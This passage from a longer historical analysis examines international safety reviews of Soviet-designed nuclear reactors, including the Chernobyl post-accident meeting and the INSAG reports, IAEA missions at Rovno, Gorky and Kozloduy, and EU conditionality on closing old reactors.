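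The 2017 Leningrad team, though, had included experts from Belgium, Canada, France and Sweden. The Novovoronezh team had seven outside experts, from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, along with four IAEA staff and a Russian observer, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Atom Media also listed Britain, France and Argentina, presumably because some of the IAEA staff came from those countries. The outside experts may have been just as demanding as their predecessors, but the visit is weak evidence of whether Russia would now open a control room to engineers from Western operators. A count of missions doesn't distinguish between the two teams.

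### What the 97% figure measures

According to the IAEA, plants checked in 93 follow-up visits had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 97% of findings. This is the best-known evidence that hosts act on criticism. World Nuclear News carried a similar IAEA figure of over 95%.

A team, usually two IAEA staff members and two or three outside experts, assigns the grades, which makes the figure more credible than a company's own progress report. But the IAEA has reasons to prefer a high score, because it runs the programme whose success the figure measures and depends on hosts for future invitations. No one else can recheck the grades from the public files.

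The figure covers only hosts that had the reviewers back, so the number of follow-up visits matters. These visits became a standard part of the programme in 1989, and by the end of 2020 the IAEA had carried out 151 after 210 missions, or about 72 for every 100. Russia, with nine follow-ups for 11 missions, was close to France, with 26 for 31. China, with ten for 13, was close to the United States, with seven for nine. Pakistan had hosted only two for six. The comparison is rough, since some visits were not yet due and some types of mission may not have needed one, but it suggests that Russia and China were about as willing as Western hosts to let reviewers check their work. The IAEA calendar lists a follow-up visit to Iran's Bushehr plant but gives no date.

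The 97% figure counts every finding equally, so even with perfect grading it would not show how much accident risk plants had removed. A plant that corrected 19 misleading labels and left one emergency pump unreliable would score 95%, though the pump might account for most of the danger. The reviewers also grade only the faults they found in the areas the host agreed to open.

An IAEA spokesperson told FactWire, a Hong Kong news agency, that an OSART mission is not a design review. Resolving all seven suggestions would still have left Leningrad Unit 4 an RBMK without a modern containment. To estimate accident risk, engineers have to work out how often each chain of failures could damage the reactor core and then add up the results. The follow-up grades do not provide those frequencies. They are evidence for the fifth test, whether hosts act, but they cover only the advice the team gave.

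### Following a finding to its grade

The suggestion about radiation doses at Leningrad shows how far an outsider can follow a finding through the published summaries. In November 2017 the team suggested that the plant consider applying the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle more consistently. This principle requires a plant to reduce doses as far as it reasonably can, even below the legal limit, both for each worker and for the workforce as a whole. The managers said they were determined to deal with the team's proposals and willing to have reviewers back.

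The reviewers returned in May 2019 and concluded that the operator had strengthened safety in response to the 2017 findings. This conclusion covers the plant as a whole and does not show whether the dose suggestion had been resolved or was still in progress. The IAEA calendar has no file on a Leningrad follow-up that would settle this.

Lithuania's Ignalina plant, which also had RBMKs, published more. An OSART team visited from 5 to 21 June 2006, and reviewers returned from 7 to 11 April 2008, while Lithuania was preparing to close the plant. The IAEA calendar links to a file for only the first visit, but the plant's website has the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to the Ignalina Nuclear Power Plant* (2008), which covers both. In reports completed after a follow-up, the agency includes the status of the plant's response to every recommendation and suggestion,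 so readers can check individual findings instead of relying on an overall percentage or a press release. The IAEA carried out both visits through its technical cooperation programme, which provides aid to member states, so in this case a host that had outside help with the cost still published the results in full.

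## Evidence from the first invitations: the Soviet Union, 1986 to 1990

At first, the Soviet government gave other countries little reason to expect openness about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The US Central Intelligence Agency learned of it two days later, first from Sweden, where experts had detected the fallout, and then from the official Soviet announcement, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020), a collection of declassified documents. But on 9 May, when the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, visited Moscow, the government offered to share information about the accident. It also let IAEA representatives see the situation at the plant, according to a Soviet account that the IAEA holds. On 21 May the agency's board decided to call a meeting of experts.

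### The Vienna meeting

At the meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, Valery Legasov, a vice director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, described the accident and his government's response. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, he also said that the Soviet Union wanted international cooperation to make its plants safer. The delegation brought a two-part report, and the foreign specialists submitted many written questions. Several Soviet experts then stayed another week to help the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, write a summary.

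The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, praised the "frank and open presentation" and reported that most participants thought the meeting had exceeded expectations.

INSAG-1 described a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply electricity until the diesel generators started. According to the Soviet account, the staff broke basic operating rules by pulling most of the control rods out of the core and switching off important safety systems. Steam then built up in the core, which increased the power, which made more steam. The Soviet experts calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

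This account did include a serious design fault. INSAG-1 explained that below about 20% of full power, a rise in an RBMK's power tended to reinforce itself, but it put most of the blame on the operators. The panel had no evidence to check whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken were sensible. It found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another, though it warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

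### What the Soviet account left out

The panel revised its view of the causes in November 1992, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). The most important omission concerned the control rods. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

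Pressing the emergency shutdown (scram) button with nearly all the rods withdrawn could therefore make the power surge worse, an effect engineers call "positive scram". The panel concluded that this effect was probably a decisive factor at Chernobyl, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

Soviet engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in 1983. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design, but did not. The engineers also planned to stop plants from withdrawing rods completely, but never did. Other warnings included an accident in Leningrad's first reactor in 1975 and a fuel failure in Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

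INSAG-7 also corrected several of the charges against the operators:

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnecting the emergency core cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had, but they left it off for too long |
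| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| The sudden fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | An operator made a mistake | The cause is unknown, and recent reports found no operator error as such |

The false statement about 700 megawatts came from Soviet experts, who made it orally in the week after the meeting. INSAG-7 still held the operators partly responsible. They could not reach the planned power, so they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at 200 megawatts. They also let the reserve of inserted control rods fall below the required minimum. They probably did not know its value, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce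 a figure. The panel put more of the blame on the design and the Soviet regulatory system than INSAG-1 had, but it did not retract that report.

Soviet leaders already knew that the operators were not the only cause. On 3 July 1986, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, the head of the investigating commission, Boris Shcherbina, reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. He blamed both gross violations by the staff and the reactor's design, called RBMKs "potentially dangerous", and wanted the country to stop building them. Plants with these reactors had 381 emergency shutdowns during the previous five-year plan. Shcherbina's commission held the Kurchatov Institute partly responsible, as scientific adviser on the reactor, and Legasov, who spoke in Vienna, was a senior official there. Savranskaya's summary of the Politburo session does not mention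 the control rods, so it does not show that the Politburo knew about positive scram, but the regulator's later inquiry established that people in the industry did.

The Soviet data nevertheless helped to expose the omission. Analysts elsewhere used the figures released in Vienna on rod positions and power distribution, and some found that steam alone could hardly account for the speed of the surge. They looked for another mechanism, and Western analyses seem to have been the first to describe positive scram publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Much of the remaining correction came from two Soviet committees. One, set up by the state safety regulator and led by N. A. Shteynberg, found that the RBMK had fallen well short of the Soviet Union's own design standards. The IAEA translated both committees' reports and published them with INSAG-7.

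The delegation in Vienna was thus more open than foreigners had expected, but it withheld the fact most damaging to the reactor's designers. The panel's members were eminent specialists, but they relied on the host's presentation and had not inspected the reactor or its records. They later wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the rods.

### Rovno, 1988

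The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1988* (1989) lists six OSART missions in 1988, including one to the Soviet Union. World Nuclear News' *WANO completes joint centre review of Rovno plant* identifies the host as Rovno, in north-western Ukraine, and calls it the first Soviet-era plant to receive an OSART team. Rovno had two VVER-440s, which started operating in 1980 and 1981, and a VVER-1000 in service since 1986.

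The annual report does not name the plant or give the mission's dates, team size or findings. It only lists the subjects that the year's six missions covered, such as maintenance, training, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. These omissions were consistent with the rules of the time, under which a mission's results belonged to the host government. Likewise, the preamble to the IAEA's *Temelin Nuclear Power Plant*, a report on a Pre-OSART mission to Czechoslovakia in the spring of 1990, leaves the report's distribution to the Czechoslovak government.

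The Rovno review is good evidence that the Soviet government would admit foreign reviewers to a working plant, but it tells us little about what they were able to see. The government also chose a plant without RBMKs, the reactor type that most concerned foreigners after Chernobyl. According to the GAO, OSART teams had reviewed 13 of the 61 operating reactors of Soviet design (21%) by late 1991, compared with 15% of all reactors worldwide. The RBMKs were short of reviewers, although Soviet designs as a whole were not.

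American officials learned about Soviet plants separately, through a joint US-Soviet committee on reactor safety that agreed in August 1988 to exchange inspectors. Callan and Brochman's *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR* describes a trip in July and August 1989 on which the two American inspectors met Soviet regulators in Moscow, in Kiev and at the Zaporozhye plant. The US regulator also holds *The Rovno Nuclear Power Plant, Power Unit 3, Design Project*, a 1,069-page Soviet safety study with a report number from one of the committee's working groups. The study's length and its subject, the newest reactor at Rovno, suggest that Soviet officials would share a good deal with a rival government, at least privately. The exchange also offered them a look at how American inspectors worked, which an OSART mission did not.

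### The Gorky heating plant, 1989

The next Soviet invitation was for an unfinished plant at Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, the prototype of the AST-500, a reactor designed to heat city buildings instead of generating electricity. Because a heating system needs only hot water, the reactor could run at about 200°C and at less than a third of the pressure in an RBMK. According to *Putting passive safety into practice at the Gorky/Voronezh AST-500 plants* (1989), an article in a Western trade magazine, the designers hoped to rely on passive safety, meaning physical effects that work without pumps or other active equipment. By then, the Gorky and Voronezh plants were both well into construction.

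*The Annual Report for 1989* (IAEA, 1990) describes the agency's two-stage review of Gorky as an expansion of its services. In May and June, 16 experts examined the safety concept behind the design and the plant's probabilistic safety study, an estimate of its accident risk. A Pre-OSART team of 14 experts followed in August and concentrated on the construction work and the preparations for operation. In November the agency presented its final report to the Soviet authorities. The annual report gives none of the findings.

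At Gorky the host opened the reactor's design to review, which the OSART rules did not require because ordinary missions do not cover design. Design was also the subject on which the Soviet account in Vienna had been least complete. The review took place before the reactor started up, when faults are cheaper to correct. However, the experts could not watch a shift crew run the reactor, and the new design had no history of accidents for the host to explain.

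Construction later stopped and the plant never supplied heat, so no one could find out whether its managers would have run it as the reviewers advised. The IAEA's review at Gorky still helped the reactor's supporters in 1994, when Voronezh was short of heating and a commission of local scientists and engineers recommended resuming work on the AST-500 plant there.

### Learning from past failures: the ASSET missions

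In 1989 the Soviet Union also received experts from the IAEA's Assessment of Safety Significant Events Teams (ASSET) programme. These experts review a plant's past safety-related events, identify the root cause of each, and judge whether the plant has done enough to prevent a repeat. If a valve failed because a technician assembled it wrongly, for example, they would ask why the training, instructions and later test had not prevented the failure. The only ASSET visit named in the agency's report for 1988 was to Brazil, so the Soviet Union was among the programme's early hosts.

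A host reveals a lot by accepting this kind of review. Managers can tidy a workshop before visitors arrive, but they can conceal last year's pump failure only by hiding the record. The method also addressed a weakness that had contributed to the Chernobyl accident, the staff's failure to learn from the earlier accident at Leningrad.

According to the IAEA, the ASSET method soon became the standard way of analysing and reporting safety-related events at every Soviet nuclear plant. This is the strongest evidence from these years that foreign advice changed Soviet practice, because the method was applied at the RBMKs and other plants the government had not offered for review. The claim comes from the agency that ran the programme, though, and plants could adopt the procedure without reporting honestly. In his foreword to INSAG-7, Blix wrote that the country had made some improvements in how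 it learned from experience, but that this and other general problems needed sustained effort.

### Why the industry opened

The IAEA's annual reports record governments' requests for reviews but not the reasons for them, so historians have to infer Soviet motives from the timing of the invitations, the choice of plants and what officials were doing elsewhere.

The need to repair the country's reputation best explains the timing of the Vienna meeting. The government made its offer to Blix 13 days after the accident, having just failed to warn its neighbours. The need persisted. In October 1989 the government asked the IAEA to check its assessments of health in the contaminated areas, and Physics Today's *International Team Examines Health in Zones Contaminated by Chernobyl* (1991) describes a "credibility gap" over its statements on the subject. Foreign experts could give reassurance that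 Soviet ministries no longer could. A government with this motive has reason to invite reviewers, but also to withhold whatever would embarrass it most, as the delegation did in Vienna.

Glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, made such invitations easier to defend. Savranskaya sees its influence in the unusually frank arguments at the Politburo session of July 1986. But the authorities applied the policy unevenly. In November 1988, the year of the Rovno mission, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing publication of a nuclear engineer's account of Chernobyl. He thought it illogical that foreigners should know more about the disaster than Soviet citizens did.

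Public protest came too late to explain the first offer. It may have mattered more by 1989, when Chernobyl clean-up workers in Ukraine were trying to form an independent organisation to monitor the work. It could also help to explain the choice of the Gorky heating plant, since heating plants have to stand near the people they serve. Gorbachev had attacked the industry in 1986 for building nuclear plants close to cities. But CIA analysts expected anti-nuclear opinion to have little effect on Soviet plans.

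The CIA estimated that the accident would delay only four or five of the 35 reactors due between 1986 and 1990, and that 80% of the reactors planned or under construction were of newer types. Rovno's third unit and the Gorky prototype were both of types the industry planned to build more of, which fits the idea that officials wanted foreign advice on their future reactors and foreign approval to help sell them. Officials may also have left out the RBMKs simply because Western engineers ran pressurised-water reactors at home and had more to teach the staff of a VVER. The evidence for an interest in technology is fairly good, because Legasov openly asked for cooperation, but the evidence for an export motive is mostly circumstantial.

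Changes in personnel and organisation may have helped too. Nuclear Engineering International reported that after Chernobyl, a new Ministry of Atomic Energy took over the plants from the power ministry, and the government formed a new state committee to supervise safety. The new officials could admit inherited faults more easily than the people who had designed the reactors. The regulator's harsh report on the RBMK fits this explanation.

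Official records are not enough to determine how much each motive mattered. Officials requesting a mission had to write about cooperation whatever their motives, and the designers, the regulator and the diplomats may each have supported the same invitation for different reasons. Savranskaya's account of the July session describes agencies trying to blame one another. It does not mention any decision about what to tell the meeting in Vienna, so the omission of the control rods could have been the leadership's policy or a choice by specialists protecting their design.

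By the end of 1989 the Soviet government was no longer the main source of new invitations. Requests from eastern Europe for OSART and ASSET missions to VVER plants rose sharply, and the IAEA began looking for ways to meet them. Communist governments were losing power across the region that autumn, and their successors had less reason to protect the reputation of Soviet reactors.

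## Evidence from harsh findings: the reviews of first-generation Soviet reactors, 1990 to 1992

In 1990 the IAEA responded to requests from eastern Europe and the Soviet Union with a single project on their VVER-440/230 reactors. *The extrabudgetary project on the safety of WWER-440/230 plants* (IAEA, 1991) explains that reviewers would look for weaknesses in design and operation and suggest improvements. The governments that ran the reactors would then decide what to do.

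Ten of these reactors were still running, according to *Examen internacional de la seguridad de las centrales nucleares WWER-440/230*, an article by Niehaus and Lederman, two of the main writers of the project's summary report. Bulgaria had four at Kozloduy, Czechoslovakia had two at Bohunice, and the Soviet Union had two each at Novovoronezh and Kola. Six others, in East Germany and Armenia, had already closed.

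The IAEA reviewed all ten working VVER-440/230 reactors, a type that worried Western experts. An OSART host could offer its best plant, but here the three host governments opened every reactor of this type, so the findings do not depend on which ones they preferred to show.

The hosts still had some influence through the project's steering committee, which advised the IAEA and reviewed its ranking of the faults before publication. All three hosts were members, along with Germany, France, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the United States joined in October 1991. Western members outnumbered the hosts, so the hosts would have found it hard to tone down the results.

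### A design review, then visits to every plant

In February 1991, 32 experts from ten countries and three international organisations examined the basic design with 25 Soviet specialists. The experts used detailed information that Soviet designers and operators had prepared for them, American studies, an investigation at the Greifswald plant in East Germany, and a list of minimum upgrades that the Soviet, Bulgarian, Czechoslovak and East German regulators had drawn up in 1989. Officials in the host countries therefore already knew the reactors needed work.

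The experts found that some safety systems had too few backups, and that these were too similar and too close together. One fire could disable several devices meant to back each other up, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The designers had not applied specifically nuclear standards to the instruments, controls and electricity supply, and had analysed only a narrow range of accidents. They had designed the emergency systems for a leak equivalent to a hole 32 mm across, although the largest pipes in the cooling circuit were 500 mm in diameter.

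The experts used the Soviet presentation to draw up questions for the site visits, whereas the 1986 Vienna meeting on Chernobyl had ended with the Soviet presentation. The IAEA's *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants* (1992) lists many of these questions. For example, the experts wanted to know whether engineers had made the same changes at the other plants as they had in Armenia and at Kola after two earlier fires. Those fires, at Greifswald in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982, had shown that a single fire could disable the equipment for cooling the reactor.

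Teams of about 15 experts then spent three weeks at each site. They went to Bohunice in April 1991, Kozloduy in June, Novovoronezh in August and Kola in September. These visits were much broader than an ordinary OSART mission because the teams examined the reactor core, safety systems, wiring and fire protection as well as the usual topics of management, training, maintenance and emergency planning. The failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev took place during the Novovoronezh visit, which lasted from 12 to 30 August.

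Other IAEA teams provided a partial check on these findings. ASSET experts visited every VVER-440/230 plant and reported the same kinds of design and operating weaknesses. Earthquake specialists went to Bohunice and Kozloduy. A Romanian earthquake had damaged Kozloduy in 1977, and two more had shaken it since. The specialists concluded that Kozloduy had serious problems even at the lowest level of shaking that international guidance recommends designing any nuclear plant to withstand.

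### From 1,300 observations to about 100 issues

By the autumn of 1991 the IAEA had a database of about 1,300 observations from the design review and the four visits. Many described the same fault at different plants. At two meetings in Vienna, experts and agency staff grouped the observations into about 100 issues and put each issue in one of four categories. Three of the categories refer to "defence in depth", the practice of giving a reactor successive layers of protection so that if one fails, the next can still prevent a disaster.

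| Category | Meaning | Response needed | Design issues | Operational issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Departure from recognised international practice | May be dealt with alongside more serious issues | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| II | Safety concern; defence in depth degraded | Action | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| III | High safety concern; defence in depth insufficient | Immediate correction, perhaps with interim measures | 29 | 16 | 45 |
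| IV | Highest safety concern; defence in depth unacceptable | Immediate action, with compensating measures until the plant solves the problem | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Of the 97 issues in the table, 60 (62%) fell into the two most serious categories. They included two-thirds of the design issues and just over half of the operational ones. The four operational issues in Category IV were managers' involvement, safety culture, emergency procedures and the condition of equipment. The IAEA thought plants could deal with most operational issues quickly. It also thought some design changes would take years and would be worth the cost only if the reactors would run for a long time.

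The 62% is a share of the kinds of fault found across the four sites, so it doesn't mean every reactor had 60 serious faults. The experts treated each issue as common to all the plants, even though a plant might already have solved it.

To choose a category, the experts first considered how far the fault weakened defence in depth. They gave more weight to faults that could help cause an accident than to those that would only make one worse. If this did not decide the category, they considered the effect on the basic safety functions, such as cooling the fuel, and how often the plant might need those functions. Finally, they considered whether the fault could lead to an accident with unacceptable consequences.

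One issue in Category IV was the water supply to the steam generators. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. In a VVER-440/230, unless the cooling circuit was leaking, the steam generators were the only way to remove this heat. The pumps that supplied their water stood close together in a turbine hall shared by two reactors.

Nineteen of the observations concerned this problem. Five came from the design review, including a proposal for the reactor to shut down automatically when the water ran low. The Bohunice team asked for the same automatic shutdown and wanted the plant to finish its planned improvements to the backup water supply. The Kozloduy team supported plans for a separate emergency supply. The Novovoronezh team recommended a new system outside the turbine hall, and the Kola team wanted an independent system well away from the existing one.

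The experts judged from past events that a plant was likely to lose this water unless it was modified, and that the loss could severely damage the core. However, the steam generators held enough water for the core to survive at least six hours after a total loss of cooling, as the fires at Greifswald and in Armenia had shown. The experts still put the issue in the highest category and recommended an extra water supply with its own power and cooling, independent of the turbine hall. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* reports that by the mid-1990s Bohunice had added an emergency system outside the hall and the other three plants were planning new ones.

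The IAEA acknowledged that the rankings were partly subjective. The equipment that carried heat away from the steam generators stood together in the turbine hall, and a single failure could have disabled it. The experts put this issue only in Category II, even though they noted that the plant could stay safe only for a limited time without this equipment.

The agency's advisory panel, INSAG, called the division between Categories III and IV "somewhat artificial" and proposed defining both as issues of high concern that needed immediate attention. The total of 60 serious issues is therefore more meaningful than the 15 in Category IV.

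### Kozloduy, June 1991

An IAEA mission to Kozloduy in 1990 had already noted several serious incidents, one of which had contaminated groundwater at the site. It also found that 217 workers had received too much radiation over the plant's lifetime, according to *Kozloduy Operating History*, a page by the International Nuclear Safety Program, a US government aid programme.

The team that visited in June 1991 found serious deficiencies in design and operation at all four units, even though Units 3 and 4 had an improved design. Important safety equipment was in poor condition, and the equipment for dealing with accidents was inadequate. Operators had too little training and inadequate emergency procedures. The plant had serious fire hazards and weak protection against them. Its emergency planning was deficient, and the team saw a general lack of safety culture.

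The sealed rooms around the reactors also leaked excessively, and the team wanted staff to find and close the main leaks. It urged the plant not to postpone that autumn's planned annealing, which heats a reactor vessel to make its steel less brittle.

*Bulgarian reactors at point of breakdown*, an article in the Australian newspaper Green Left, quotes an IAEA list of faults that includes core design limits "unknown to Bulgarian staff". The IAEA's database supports this with a recommendation that Kozloduy obtain the basis of the core design from the Soviet designers. The staff were running reactors without fully knowing their safe limits. The GAO reported that Kozloduy also had too few skilled operators, and that IAEA experts thought sending some would be the most valuable short-term help.

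The IAEA told the Bulgarian government that it would be "imprudent" to continue operating the four units. Its director general, Hans Blix, wrote to the prime minister urging improvements that would allow the reactors to run, even temporarily. This was much blunter than the advice of an ordinary OSART team, but the agency did not call for the plant to close permanently.

The government accepted the team's conclusions but replied that the four units produced about 25% of Bulgaria's electricity, so shutting them all down immediately would have severe economic and social consequences. The government and the agency agreed that Units 3 and 4, which were already down for scheduled work, would restart first. Units 1 and 2 would then shut down for repairs.

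The plant restarted Unit 4 in August and shut down Unit 1 in September. It restarted Unit 3 in November and shut down Unit 2 on 26 November. By then the plant was running at less than half capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bulgaria Shuts Reactor at Criticized Plant* (1991).

This arrangement avoided a sudden loss of a quarter of the country's electricity, but it left the two oldest units available over the summer, after the IAEA had warned against running them. Bulgaria acted on the advice only as fast as its electricity supply allowed. Unit 2 did not shut down for repairs until five months after the team's visit, even though the IAEA had noted in its list of faults that the unit's reactor vessel needed annealing.

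On 9 July Blix convened a meeting of officials from Bulgaria and seven other countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, along with the European Commission, the World Bank and WANO. The German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, wanted Kozloduy to close permanently, according to Green Left. At later meetings in Brussels, officials instead worked out a rescue plan, based on a WANO proposal, for the Commission to finance and supervise. It covered:

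- general safety problems
- urgent "housekeeping" problems
- cooperation with the French nuclear plant at Bugey
- a stronger role for the Bulgarian regulator
- a study of the country's electricity supply

That month the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, set aside 11.5 million ECU (about $14.6 million) in emergency aid for the plant. In 1990 and 1991 the Commission committed a total of 74 million ECU to nuclear safety across all its programmes for eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, according to CORDIS's *PHARE/TACIS nuclear safety progress report*.

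WANO had a team at Kozloduy by October, according to a government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. WANO ran the housekeeping work and the partnership with Bugey, while the IAEA advised the Bulgarian regulator on what Units 3 and 4 needed before they restarted. The Bulgarian government replaced the plant's management twice in 1991. By November 1994, funding for projects at the plant came to about 30 million ECU from the European Union and 24 million from an international fund, according to Hansard (1994). The 24 million was conditional on Bulgaria closing the four old units as early as possible.

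### Bohunice and the two Soviet plants

At Bohunice, the IAEA's team found that the plant had made significant improvements to the original design. Some basic weaknesses remained, especially in instruments and controls and in the separation of safety equipment. The team recommended better procedures, more information for operators when reactor conditions were changing, and better plans for emergencies and accidents. The agency did not tell Czechoslovakia that running the reactors would be imprudent.

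The Soviet plants also fared better than Kozloduy. Niehaus and Lederman write that the teams did not find Kozloduy's main deficiencies, especially the poor state of its equipment, at the Czechoslovak and Soviet plants. But the IAEA's ranking report concluded that equipment at all four sites needed significant improvement, and that some of it was in such poor condition that essential safety systems could have failed. These accounts can both be true if all four plants were poorly maintained and Kozloduy was by far the worst.

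The plants had also responded differently to the Armenian fire. Engineers in Armenia then installed a separate network of power cables that let staff reconnect one pump from each important safety system in about an hour. Kola and Bohunice had installed something similar. The Soviet plant at Novovoronezh had not finished its version nine years after the fire, and Kozloduy still needed one.

Some of the advice to the Soviet plants was specific. At Novovoronezh, the team wanted staff to keep certain valves open during normal operation because those valves were on the single pipe that carried backup water to the steam generators. It also wanted staff to measure the effect of every group of control rods on the reactor's power. At Kola, the reviewers recommended measuring how fast the sealed rooms leaked and promptly deciding how to improve them. They also advised that the designer of each new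 fuel load should update its technical requirements instead of leaving this to a technician.

Reviewers could hardly have made such observations from a polished presentation, so the observations are good evidence that the Soviet hosts met the third test and let the teams see how the plants actually worked, although outsiders cannot tell what the teams missed.

Some operating problems were common to all four sites. Managers generally set low standards, accepted poor performance and did not enforce the rules. None of the plants had a quality assurance programme. Emergency procedures were missing or too poor to rely on, and operator training did not prepare staff for the full range of possible accidents. The teams did not study the national regulators in detail but found them weak at inspection and ineffective at identifying safety problems. Yet the reactors had good production records. Niehaus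 and Lederman attribute many of the differences from international practice to the operators' long isolation from colleagues abroad.

### The RBMK reviews

The RBMKs received less international scrutiny during this period. According to the GAO, the first ASSET mission to the Soviet Union, in 1989, went to the RBMKs at Ignalina, so the government had not kept the IAEA away from these reactors altogether. But that mission reviewed past events at a single plant, a much narrower task than the VVER-440/230 project.

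In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the IAEA extended its programme to RBMKs and newer VVERs. Russia had 11 operating RBMKs, and Ukraine and Lithuania had two each. The first and last units were built 17 years apart, and specialists divided them into three generations, of which the first caused the most concern. Findings from one RBMK therefore did not necessarily apply to another. By late 1994 international experts had agreed on the main safety issues for every type of Soviet reactor, and the IAEA had ranked the issues by urgency, as it had for the VVER-440/230.

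RBMK operators also had less reason to expect American help in return for openness. In 1991 officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed safety aid for these reactors because they thought the basic design and fire safety problems would make it ineffective. The commission's chairman wanted the Soviet Union to shut the reactors as quickly as possible and feared that aid might look like approval to keep running them. An RBMK operator who admitted serious faults could therefore expect American officials to call for closure rather than offer to pay for repairs. The European Community, however, promised money to make both RBMKs and old VVERs safer.

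### Why the hosts accepted bad publicity

These governments allowed the IAEA to publish far more than OSART hosts were required to allow. In September 1991, less than three months after the Kozloduy visit ended, the agency described the plant's faults in a paper for general distribution. It published the ranking report in February 1992 and a summary, *The Safety of WWER-440 Model 230 Nuclear Power Plants*, later that year. Anyone could read individual observations about named plants, including the Soviet ones.

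However, the hosts were in political and financial crisis. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had new governments with less need to defend Soviet reactors, and all three hosts needed money. During the reviews, WANO prepared a programme of studies on 13 safety problems, which Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union were to submit to the European Commission for funding. At Kozloduy, a very bad report led to an aid package within weeks. A host in this position has reason to accept criticism, because it supports the host's request for help.

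The project is therefore strong evidence that foreign teams can find serious faults when governments open all their reactors of one type, but weaker evidence that a richer and more confident rival would grant the same access. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia were hardly rivals of the West by 1991. The Soviet Union is a better example because it was still a nuclear superpower when it admitted the teams to Novovoronezh and Kola. But it too wanted aid, and it no longer existed when the ranking report came out.

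The IAEA could not force anyone to act on the findings, so in Bulgaria it had to negotiate. In Germany, national authorities could legally refuse to let reactors run, and the four reactors of this type at Greifswald closed after reunification because they could not meet West German standards.

Western governments were also slow to pay for the reviews. The IAEA expected the project to cost about $3 million in 1991 and 1992 and relied on voluntary contributions. Spain pledged $300,000 on condition that the money went to Spanish experts and equipment. In September 1991 the agency reported that contributions were well below the project's needs and appealed for more.

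By the spring of 1992, member states and international organisations had given $643,000 in cash, about a fifth of the estimated cost, and 2,567 days of experts' time. France gave the most time, at 454 days, followed by Russia with 404, nearly twice as many as the United States.

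## Evidence from comparing similar reactors: closure for EU membership, continued operation elsewhere

After Czechoslovakia split up, the ten VVER-440/230 reactors that the IAEA had reviewed in 1991 belonged to Bulgaria, Russia and Slovakia, which kept Bohunice. Bulgaria and Slovakia wanted to join the European Union (EU), but Russia did not. Lithuania, another applicant, had RBMKs, as Russia did. Foreign experts had criticised both designs wherever they ran, but the EU could make closure a condition of membership only for the applicants.

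### Grants in return for promises to close

Western governments first tried to use aid to get reactors closed. In February 1993 they set up a Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends to former communist countries. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) describes a strategy in which donors would pay for quick, fairly cheap improvements to the VVER-440/230s and RBMKs, and those reactors would then close as soon as practical. Newer reactors could receive larger loans.

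In June 1993 Bulgaria accepted the first grant, 24 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for fire protection, inspections, control room equipment and an emergency water system at Kozloduy. In return it promised to close Units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and Units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998. But according to INSP, the government meant to close Units 1 and 2 only after upgrading Unit 5 or 6 and building a pumped-storage plant. It would close Units 3 and 4 only after upgrading both of those newer units and three heating plants.

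The grant also gave Bulgaria a reason to break its promise. The improvements cost 125.1 million ECU. The state electricity company paid 57.8 million (46%) of this and did not want to scrap reactors it had just paid to repair. The EBRD had no further instalments to withhold. In March 1998 Bulgaria confirmed that it would not meet the deadlines, and a month later the bank agreed to postpone them.

Bulgaria did give way on a narrower request, for more tests of the Unit 1 reactor vessel, which Western governments feared had become brittle. It restarted the unit in October 1995 despite the request, but then agreed to shut it in May 1996 so that contractors could cut samples from the vessel. The European Commission paid about 10.9 million ECU for the tests and replacement fuel. The results were better than many experts had predicted. The French and German safety institutes accepted this but still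 wanted major upgrades if the unit was to run beyond 1998.

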